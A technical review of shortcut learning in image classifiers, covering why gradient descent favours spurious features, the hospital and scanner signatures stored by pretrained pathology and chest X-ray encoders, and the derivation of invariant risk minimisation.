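The weights above are statistically justified, but a neural network may rely on a shortcut more heavily than they imply. Geirhos and colleagues borrow the term "principle of least effort" from linguistics for the tendency to learn whichever solution is easiest. Which solution is easiest depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. For example, the network that sorted stars from moons by their position was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network would not have learned that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

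Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that agreed with the label in 90% of cases and a shortcut that agreed no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier did, and with a large enough factor they preferred it to the core feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. ResNet-18, a standard image network, also relied too much on the larger shape in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label.

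Many medical shortcuts are probably highly available in this sense. A scanner's noise covers the entire image, and a drain has sharp edges, whereas a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line. However, Hermann and colleagues did not test medical images.

### How gradient descent favours the shortcut

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps, each changing the weights to reduce the loss. With cross-entropy, the strength of the push from one image equals the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If an untrained network gives every image a probability of 0.5, every push has a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned the drain and gives an aligned pneumothorax a probability of 0.99, the push from that image is only 0.01. Most images are aligned, so little push remains for the network to learn the lung sign. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*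 (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes the network as then overfitting to the remaining misaligned cases.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer. The real signal is an XOR, so the label depends on whether two inputs agree or differ, and neither input is useful alone. The shortcut is a single input that usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and its confident predictions on cases where the shortcut matches the label then suppress learning of the XOR. Accuracy approaches 100% on those cases and 0% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

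The proof assumes that the share of misaligned cases shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually learned the XOR too, but kept the shortcut in separate neurons. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single neuron, the signal grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of misaligned cases, so it grows more than four times as fast with 10% misaligned cases as with 1%.

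*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches a partly conflicting conclusion. In its analysis, training favours shortcuts when each step uses the whole dataset, but favours the real features when each step uses a small random batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use batches, but their proof requires very large ones, which contain little random variation. This may explain the difference.

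Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked whether a model would still use a shortcut if a real feature determined the label perfectly, so that the shortcut added no information and the real feature alone could drive the loss to zero. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the real feature, always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of examples. The other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of examples. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

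Puli and colleagues' explanation depends on the *margin*, which is the model's output multiplied by the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$). It is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so a model that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights. Earlier work proved that a linear model in this situation approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues build on these proofs.

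A large shortcut feature helps keep the sum of squared weights small. In the experiment, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the real feature, but adds only 0.01 to the sum instead of 1. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, which the model can memorise by matching its remaining weights to their noise. The benefit to each memorised example grows in proportion to the number of noise values, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the real feature if examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the noise values are numerous enough and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as in this experiment.

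The result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found linear models relatively unbiased. The results probably differ because neither feature in their study predicted the class perfectly, so the two classes overlapped. A linear model then has a finite best solution, and making a feature ten times as large only makes its best weight ten times smaller.

If large margins cause shortcut learning, penalising them should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tried four such penalties on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 71% to between 76% and 81%, averaged over two runs.

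Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only major cause. They studied linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot the label and so gives no incentive for ever larger margins. Their data form clusters, and the large clusters contain the aligned cases. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight for a cluster's direction is

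$$w=\frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2+\pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $\sigma^2$ is the average spread within clusters. Without any spread, $\pi$ cancels out and the size of the cluster makes no difference. With $m=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. The model therefore favours the features of the majority even though nothing rewards large margins.

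Both accounts can be right. In Puli and colleagues' data, the real feature has the same value in every example with a given label, whereas Lim and colleagues' clusters are spread out. Medical images are probably closer to the second case, since a collapsed lung looks different in every patient. Controlling the margins is therefore unlikely to be a complete remedy.

Li and colleagues changed the training objective more radically. Their generative classifiers learn what whole images with each label look like, so learning the shortcut alone is not enough. On Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides, ordinary classifiers were 95.2% accurate on slides from the training hospitals and 78.3% accurate on slides from an unseen hospital. The generative classifier scored 98.3% and 90.8%. This fits the view that the ordinary objective is part of the problem, but the models also had different architectures,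 and Li and colleagues call the results on this dataset noisy.

### Which additional data help

A million more patients from hospitals A and B would not fix the model in the invented example. The drain would still match the diagnosis in 85% of cases, and its weight would only get closer to 1.73. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about real datasets, whose systematic biases persist even when the number of images grows by orders of magnitude.

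More of the same data could help in the situation Puli and colleagues describe, where a real feature predicts the label perfectly but the model memorises the exceptions to the shortcut. Each new batch brings more exceptions, and Puli and colleagues' proof no longer applies once there are too many for the available noise values. But a large network can memorise so many images that reaching that point may take an impractical amount of data.

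Adding images in which the link between drains and pneumothorax differs changes the solution. Suppose a fourth hospital contributes 1,000 training images taken before treatment, with the same proportions as at C. A visible drain still adds 1.73 to the log-odds, because the new hospital supplies no images with drains. But a drain is now absent in 650 of the 1,500 patients with a pneumothorax and in 1,350 of the 1,500 without one, so its absence subtracts only 0.73. A patient with the lung sign and no drain gets $1.10-0.73=0.37$, or a probability of 59%. At C, the model now detects 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax, as many as the lung sign alone would allow. It still uses the drain wherever one is visible, so it would make many errors at a hospital where most drains were placed for another reason.

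Adding a new data source can also introduce a new shortcut. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding chest X-rays from a second source can introduce spurious correlations that hurt performance, and that balancing the datasets sometimes hurts it too. The hospital shortcut found by Zech and colleagues requires only two recognisable sources with different rates of disease. In the invented example, the fourth hospital helps partly because it has the same prevalence as the other hospitals.

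Developers can imitate a different link between disease and shortcut by giving misaligned cases more weight in the loss. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, show that if the weighting makes the label independent of the shortcut, the best possible predictor uses only the disease's own effect on the image. They assume that the disease and the shortcut do not cause each other. That assumption fits their example, an eye disease and camera quality, better than a drain that doctors insert because of the diagnosis. The method still works for the invented hospitals, where weighting each misaligned case 5.67 times as heavily as an aligned one reduces the drain's weight to zero.

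A trained network may not reach this best predictor. Puli and colleagues point out that when a model can fit every training example, weighting the examples leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. Discarding some of the aligned cases changes it, but leaves the model fewer images to learn from, so it overfits more easily.

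## Do pretrained medical encoders carry shortcuts with them?

Every pathology encoder in the studies below stores information about which hospital a slide came from, and chest X-ray encoders commonly store the patient's sex, even though foundation models do most of their training before anyone gives them a diagnosis to predict. This information becomes a shortcut only if a classifier head uses it. In pathology, experiments show that heads do use it when the hospital predicts the diagnosis. For chest X-rays, most of the evidence is about what researchers can decode from the encoder rather than what heads use.

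### How the information gets in

Many encoders learn by *self-supervision*, in which the training task comes from the images alone. In one common version, the network receives two copies of an image, cropped and altered differently, and must give them similar representations without giving every image the same one. Anything that the two copies share and other images lack makes this easier. Two crops from one microscope slide show similar tissue, but they also share the shade of the laboratory's dye and the sharpness of its scanner. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) acknowledges that it is unsurprising for a method designed to capture differences between images to capture those between hospitals, since these are real differences too.

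How much of this information an encoder keeps depends partly on how training alters the images. If training recolours each copy of an image at random, the shade of the dye no longer helps the encoder match the copies. But hospitals also differ in how they preserve tissue, which scanners they use and which patients they treat. The pathology encoders UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath all store which hospital an image came from, although their developers trained them with DINOv2, whose standard recipe includes random recolouring and blurring.

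Other encoders learn by matching images to text, such as radiology reports. Recognising the scanner can help with this matching even if the report doesn't mention it. For example, pneumonia was more common among patients X-rayed on Mount Sinai's ward scanners, so recognising the scanner would help a network find the right report. This requires a correlation between how an image was made and what it shows, whereas self-supervision on images can teach an encoder to recognise the scanner without one.

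### Hospital signatures in pathology

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine pathology encoders with 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters. To keep differences between hospitals from reflecting differences in disease, they compared slides of the same organ and type of disease: lung tumours from five sources, and lymph nodes of breast cancer patients from two Dutch hospitals. They cut the slides into small patches and trained linear probes to identify the source from the frozen encoders' output.

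On new patients, the probes distinguished the two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. For most encoders, they also identified the source of more than 90% of the lung patches, compared with 20% by chance. Kömen and colleagues then tried stain normalisation, a common remedy that standardises the slides' colours before encoding. For most encoders, accuracy remained above 80% on the lung slides and above 97% on the lymph nodes.

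A linear probe can show that hospital information is present, but not how prominent it is. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined which images an encoder places close together. They took 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, and defined a *robustness index*:

$$R_{50}=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}},$$

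with both counts added up over all patches. Above 1, cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. Only one of the ten foundation models they tested, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than its predecessor Phikon (0.84). Yet a linear classifier could identify the centre of 96% of patches from Virchow2's output and 99% from Phikon-v2's. The two encoders hardly differ in whether the centre is decodable, but they differ a great deal in how far it determines which images look alike to them.

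Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, such as other patches from the same slide, count in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio and pull it towards 1. The later version of the index, which is part of the PathoROB benchmark, ignores them. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this public benchmark, which is built from 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres, and reported robustness deficits in all 20 encoders tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works, the hospital could be decoded with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which describes a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that PathoROB scores range from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness.

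The new index also has a weakness, because it does not score every encoder on the same patches. It compares two kinds of neighbour: patches with the same biology from another hospital, and patches with different biology from the same hospital. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) found that only 10–46% of patches had a neighbour of either kind among their nearest 11. The index left out the remaining patches.

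Their alternative extends the search until it finds five neighbours of each kind, then compares the average distances. Each patch gets a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if matching tissue from another hospital is closer and negative if different tissue from the same hospital is closer. The table shows five of the 20 pathology encoders and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. The accuracies come from classifiers that label each patch by majority vote among its nearest neighbours.

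| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but their margins are at opposite ends of the range, so a developer who compared them only on tumour accuracy would miss this difference. Even Virchow2 places about one patch in eight at least as close to different tissue from the same hospital as to matching tissue from another hospital.

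Across the pathology encoders, higher hospital accuracy almost always goes with a smaller median margin (rank correlation −0.94). Grisi and colleagues concede that all three robustness scores they compared mostly reproduce the ranking by hospital accuracy, but they see an advantage in theirs because it shows which patches are vulnerable. Hospital accuracy and the margin agree partly because the nearest-neighbour classifier and the margin both depend on the same distances. A linear probe might rank the encoders differently, because it can detect hospital information even when that information has very little effect on distances.

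### When a head uses the hospital

To test whether a diagnostic model would use this information, Kömen and colleagues varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in a 2024 study. They trained linear heads on the frozen encoders to distinguish tumour from normal tissue in the lymph node slides. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour, and each hospital supplied half of the patches. In the first set, the two hospitals supplied equal numbers of tumour patches. In the others, the first hospital supplied 67%, 83% and 100% of the tumour patches. The test set always had tumour only from the second hospital and normal tissue only from the first, the reverse of the last training set.

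With the balanced training set, accuracy was above 90%. It fell as the correlation grew stronger, and when all the tumour patches came from one hospital, it was below the 50% expected from guessing. The number of patches and the share of tumours stayed the same, so the likely cause is the changed link between hospital and diagnosis. Zech and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence by varying the pneumonia rates at two hospitals, but the models here are large encoders whose weights were not trained on the diagnostic labels. Stain normalisation helped somewhat, though accuracy with the most extreme training set remained below chance.

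The most extreme set is not an entirely fair test because the tumour patches in its training data are exactly the patches from the first hospital. The head therefore cannot learn from the labels whether to detect tumour or hospital. The 83% set is more informative because 5,000 of its patches contradict the hospital shortcut, and accuracy had already dropped clearly there. The size of the drop is less certain because the patches came from only 14 slides per hospital.

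The experiment also shows that how easily a probe can decode the hospital from an encoder's features is a poor guide to how much a head trained on those features will rely on it. UNI and Virchow carried stronger hospital signatures than older encoders such as Ciga, yet the heads trained on them did slightly better and were more stable, particularly in the 67% and 83% sets. Kömen and colleagues do not establish why, but the newer encoders probably also make the tumour easier to recognise, so the head has less to gain from using the hospital. Grisi and colleagues report that linear heads lost less performance to shortcuts when trained on encoders with a higher median margin. This suggests that the prominence of the hospital relative to the biology matters more than whether a probe can detect it.

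De Jong and colleagues tested whether classifiers use the centre without changing the data. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours and examined the errors. If the centre made no difference, the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the patch's own centre about one time in five. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. This is direct evidence that the centre misleads a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a linear head can give little weight to the parts of a representation that carry the centre. They found that linear heads tended to fail on the same patches, which could mean that the centre misled them too. But those patches might simply be difficult, so Kömen and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence about linear heads.

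The consequences can be serious for a patient. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

Other researchers have reported more favourable results. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN showed "encouraging robustness" to new stains and scanners in controlled experiments on soft tissue tumours, especially when training included a few slides with varied staining. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology encoders against eleven realistic image changes and found them consistently more robust than ResNets, an older family of networks.

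These results are compatible with Kömen and colleagues' because changing how a slide looks mainly tests for acquisition shift. If the stain is unrelated to the diagnosis in the training data, a head is unlikely to rely on it, so a new stain may have little effect on performance. Another head using the same encoder can still learn a hospital shortcut if most of the tumours in its training data came from one hospital. To find out whether a head will learn a shortcut, a developer therefore has to train it on data that contains the correlation and test it on data where the correlation is reversed.

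### What chest X-ray encoders store

MedCLIP is an image-text encoder trained on several chest X-ray collections, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Training uses a medical vocabulary to estimate how similar any X-ray and any text are in content, so each X-ray doesn't need its own report. Pedersen and colleagues froze MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear probes at successive depths.

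These probes predict the disease, not the drain or the scanner. To look for shortcuts, Pedersen and colleagues measured each probe's confidence, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, and compared it between groups of patients. They relied on earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues with artificial shortcuts, in which noise across the whole image affected confidence in early layers and a small red square affected it in later layers. By analogy, scanner noise should affect confidence in early layers and a drain should affect it in later ones.

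For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks and then rose sharply in patients with the disease. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with the network using chest drains as a shortcut. But confidence also rose in patients without a drain, and the network may detect the collapsed lung itself in these later layers. The confidence measure also doesn't distinguish probabilities above 0.5 from those below it, so it can't show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards pneumothorax.

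MedCLIP's final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a much larger gap in a DenseNet-121 trained on the same collection (0.940 against 0.770). Pedersen and colleagues cite another comparison in which six image-text encoders, including MedCLIP, all did better on images with drains. The small gap for MedCLIP's final probe may underestimate the effect, since some drain labels were wrong.

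The scores for pneumothorax in PadChest are more suggestive of a shortcut. PadChest's images come from two manufacturers' scanners, Philips and Imaging Dynamics, and in the training data pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common in the Philips images (0.64% against 0.08%). In the test data, the AUROC was 0.801 for Philips images, 0.852 for Imaging Dynamics images, and 0.875 for the two together. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern, a pooled score above both separate scores, with two hospitals.

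Given the number of cases in each group, the pooled score could reach 0.875 only if Philips images with pneumothorax outranked healthy Imaging Dynamics images at least 94% of the time. They outranked healthy Philips images only 80% of the time, so the head tended to score healthy Philips images higher than healthy Imaging Dynamics images. It may have used the scanner itself, the "R" marker in the Imaging Dynamics images, or a real difference between the patients sent to each machine. Nobody manipulated the scanner or the drain in this study, so its results can't show which explanation is correct. The scores are also imprecise because there were only 82 cases of pneumothorax, four of them from Imaging Dynamics.

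Chest X-ray encoders also store demographic information, as Kim and colleagues' results for sex showed. Some auditing tools look for it with more than a linear probe. ShortKit-ML, which Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, describe, is free software with 20 detection methods. It looks for

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0,$$

where $E$ is the representation, $A$ is an attribute such as sex, $Y$ is the diagnosis and $I$ is conditional mutual information. In words, it asks whether the representation still reveals the patient's sex among patients with the same diagnosis. As Cajas and colleagues acknowledge, a positive result shows only that the attribute is decodable.

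Cajas and colleagues benchmarked 13 of the methods. On CheXpert, six to eight methods detected sex in each of seven encoders, and six or seven detected age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, five or six detected sex in each of four encoders, and five detected age and race. Three of the methods also reported a detection every time on artificial data that contained no signal, so these counts overstate the evidence. Without those three, the counts fall to three to five out of ten for CheXpert and two or three out of ten for MIMIC-CXR.

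The corrected counts matter most for race. Linear probes detected sex in most of the encoders but never race, and Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders store race in a weaker or non-linear form. But only two of the ten remaining methods detected race for RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR. One of the two, called "frequency", also always gave false alarms on artificial representations of 512 numbers (RAD-DINO's have 768), which leaves a single clustering method. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, so the encoders may well contain this information, but their own results only weakly support the idea that auditors miss it by using linear probes. Combining all non-White patients in MIMIC-CXR into one group may also have hidden some of the signal.

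Testing patients without any disease finding helps check whether sex is decodable only because men and women have different diseases. In MIMIC-CXR, five methods, including the linear probe, still detected sex in these patients. In CheXpert, only one did, and it was one of the three that always raise an alarm. The CheXpert group had 259 patients, and this small size may explain part of the difference.

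### Changing the correlation during pretraining

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how such information gets into the encoder, because it changed the data used to train the encoder, whereas the pathology experiments changed the data used to train the head. The study used everyday photographs and tested the traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels, which people can barely see.

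Photographs of different things tend to come from different equipment and software. In captioned images from the web, for example, football pictures have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, JPEG compression settings are very weakly associated with the object in the picture, with a Cramér's V (0 means no association, 1 is the maximum) of 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version. Encoders pretrained on the larger version still stored more information about compression and cameras than those pretrained on the smaller one. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, since the two versions differ in other ways.

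Stojnić and colleagues therefore resaved the ImageNet photographs with 22 different compression settings. They assigned each class one setting, varied the share of photographs that received it, and gave the rest a random setting. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each version. When the settings were all random, a linear probe could hardly recover them from the representation. The probe did better as the correlation between setting and class grew stronger. The networks also stored more about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated, so they apparently learned a general sensitivity to fine pixel patterns.

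When compression setting and class were highly correlated in training, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs that followed the same assignment of settings to classes. To measure reliance on the settings more directly, Stojnić and colleagues classified test photographs by their nearest neighbours, comparing accuracy when a photograph had the same setting as the photographs of its own class with accuracy when it had the same setting as the photographs of the wrong classes. Only the compression differed, and the gap in accuracy widened as the correlation during training increased.

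They repeated the experiment with image-text training, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which camera settings correlated with the subject to different degrees (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). When the correlation was stronger, the camera settings interfered more with recognising content. A probe's accuracy at recovering the settings followed a less clear pattern, so an audit that used only probing could have missed the effect.

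These experiments used no medical images. Image-text training on hospital data probably has the same effect, because reports also correlate with scanners, but none of the studies described here has shown this by manipulating a medical encoder's pretraining data. Random recolouring, blurring and conversion to greyscale together greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to both compression and cameras, but this remedy may not transfer well to X-rays. These are already grey, and enough blurring to hide a scanner's noise might also hide the faint line of a small pneumothorax.

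### Does the source of pretraining matter?

Pretraining on medical images does not reliably make an encoder less prone to shortcuts than pretraining on photographs. In Grisi and colleagues' comparison, the hospital was harder to decode from DINOv2-B, which learned from photographs, than from any of the 20 pathology encoders. DINOv2-B was also the least accurate at recognising tumours, so pathology pretraining does help with that task. But DINOv2-B's median margin of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 pathology encoders. For those 11, training on slides had improved tumour recognition but made the hospital more dominant relative to the biology.

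Encoders pretrained on photographs can also capture demographic information. In Cajas and colleagues' CheXpert test, a linear probe detected sex in all five general-purpose encoders, as it did in RAD-DINO. Sex affects the shape of the chest, so an encoder that represents shapes well may preserve it even without pretraining on X-rays. In MedSigLIP, a medical image-text encoder, the probe detected sex on MIMIC-CXR but not on CheXpert.

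More pretraining data seems to make encoders more robust, although the evidence can look contradictory. Kömen and colleagues found in 2024 that newer pathology encoders, trained on more data, carried stronger hospital signatures. In the PathoROB results, by contrast, encoders with more training data tended to be more robust, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives the correlation as 0.692. Linear probes measure whether the hospital can be identified, while the robustness index measures how strong the hospital signal is relative to the biological one. A larger dataset could strengthen both signals. But Yajnik and colleagues found that mid-sized encoders such as UNI2 and Virchow2 coped with altered images about as well as larger ones, or better.

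BIFOLD reports that image-text encoders were also among the most robust in PathoROB. A plausible reason is that slide descriptions mention the tissue but not the shade of the dye, so learning to match images to text favours features of the tissue. The experiments with captioned photographs show that this advantage isn't guaranteed, because the text may also correlate with the equipment.

Rankings of encoders also depend on the test data. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on two other benchmarks. One of these uses slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection that supplied all of Midnight-12k's pretraining data, and Grisi and colleagues warn that this overlap may partly explain its result there. Further training can improve a low score. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such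 training raised the PathoROB index by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9, with only small changes in how well neighbouring patches matched in tissue class.

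## What does invariant risk minimisation require, and how is it computed?

Information about the source hospital in a pretrained encoder's features does harm only when a classification head uses it, but ordinary training (ERM) rewards the head for using it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires one classifier to be optimal in every training environment. Developers need to know which environment each image came from, but they don't need to label chest drains or even suspect that drains are a problem.

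*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states the key assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relevant ones stay the same. Splitting one hospital's images at random into two environments would not help, because every correlation would be equally strong in both halves.

### From causal discovery to IRM

The idea comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a way to identify which measured variables directly cause a target variable. It starts from the observation that the target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under any interference that doesn't act on the target itself. Its distribution given a different set of variables may change.

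Their method tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relationship to the target in all environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of the target gene varied more when the experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, so the empty subset failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method has at least a 95% chance of naming no false causes.

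This guarantee makes the method conservative. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. It would also identify none for the invented hospitals A and B, because half of the patients at each have a pneumothorax and the empty subset passes again.

The method is also impractical for images. Each additional variable doubles the number of subsets, so 20 variables give more than a million, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. A pixel is not a sensible candidate for a cause either, since it may show lung in one patient and a rib in the next. IRM therefore learns a representation instead of searching through subsets of the input. The goal is to find the invariant representation that predicts best, whereas Peters and colleagues keep only the variables that all the invariant subsets share.

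### What counts as invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues say that a representation $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments if some classifier $w$ is optimal on top of it in all of them at once. IRM looks for the representation and classifier with the lowest total loss that meet this condition:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

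Here $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ to the image and then $w$ to the result. The inequality means that no classifier $v$ has a lower loss than $w$ in any training environment.

With squared error or cross-entropy, the best possible classifier outputs the expected label given the representation. The condition therefore amounts to

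$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of training environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. If the label is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, the expected label is the probability of disease. In other words, among patients whom the representation describes identically, the same share must have the disease at every hospital. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, who was one of the authors of the original IRM paper, writes this as $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$ for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers. Once you know the representation, learning which hospital the patient attended tells you nothing more about the diagnosis.

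The counts from hospitals A and B are enough to check this:

| Patients with the same description | Share with pneumothorax, A | Share with pneumothorax, B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50% | 50% |
| Lung sign present | 75% | 75% |
| Drain present | 90% | 80% |
| Both present | 96% | 92% |

A representation of these two features only determines which of the four combinations of sign and drain are treated as the same. Of the 15 possible groupings, only three satisfy the condition. One puts all patients together, and another separates images in which sign and drain agree from those in which they differ. Both give every patient a predicted probability of 50% and have a loss of 0.69 per hospital. The third groups patients by the lung sign and has a lower loss of 0.56, so it is the IRM solution.

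The sign passes the test because, in this example, its link to the disease and the disease's prevalence are the same at both hospitals. If prevalence differed, a patient with the sign would be more likely to have a pneumothorax at one hospital than at the other, and the sign would fail the test too.

### A worked example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the principle with a regression problem, their Example 1, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

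$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,v)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one training environment $\sigma^2$ is 10 and in the other it is 20.

A regression of $Y$ on both variables weights each by how precisely it indicates $Y$. Because $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1, the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. A regression on $X_2$ alone has the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$.

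| Variables used | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has by far the largest training error of the three, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the regression on both variables. ERM on the pooled data therefore gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.94 and $X_1$ a coefficient of 0.06.

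Arjovsky and colleagues allow new environments to change $X_2$ in any way, for instance by fixing it at a million. The ERM predictor would then be wrong by about 940,000, while the invariant predictor, which uses only $X_1$, would be no worse than before. If all such changes are possible, only the invariant predictor has a finite worst-case error.

Several older methods do not find this solution. Minimising the error in the worst training environment is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the training errors, so the resulting model still relies mostly on $X_2$. Some domain adaptation methods look for a representation with the same distribution in every environment, which rules out $X_1$ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, so it also rejects $X_1$, because the noise in $Y$ has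 a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM accepts $X_1$ because it compares only the expected value of $Y$ across environments.

### Deriving IRMv1

The condition in the IRM problem is expensive to check. For each candidate representation, a program would have to find the best classifier in every environment, then alter the representation slightly and start again. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty:

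$$L(\Phi,w)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\Big].$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to the ordinary loss. With $\lambda=0$, only the ordinary loss remains.

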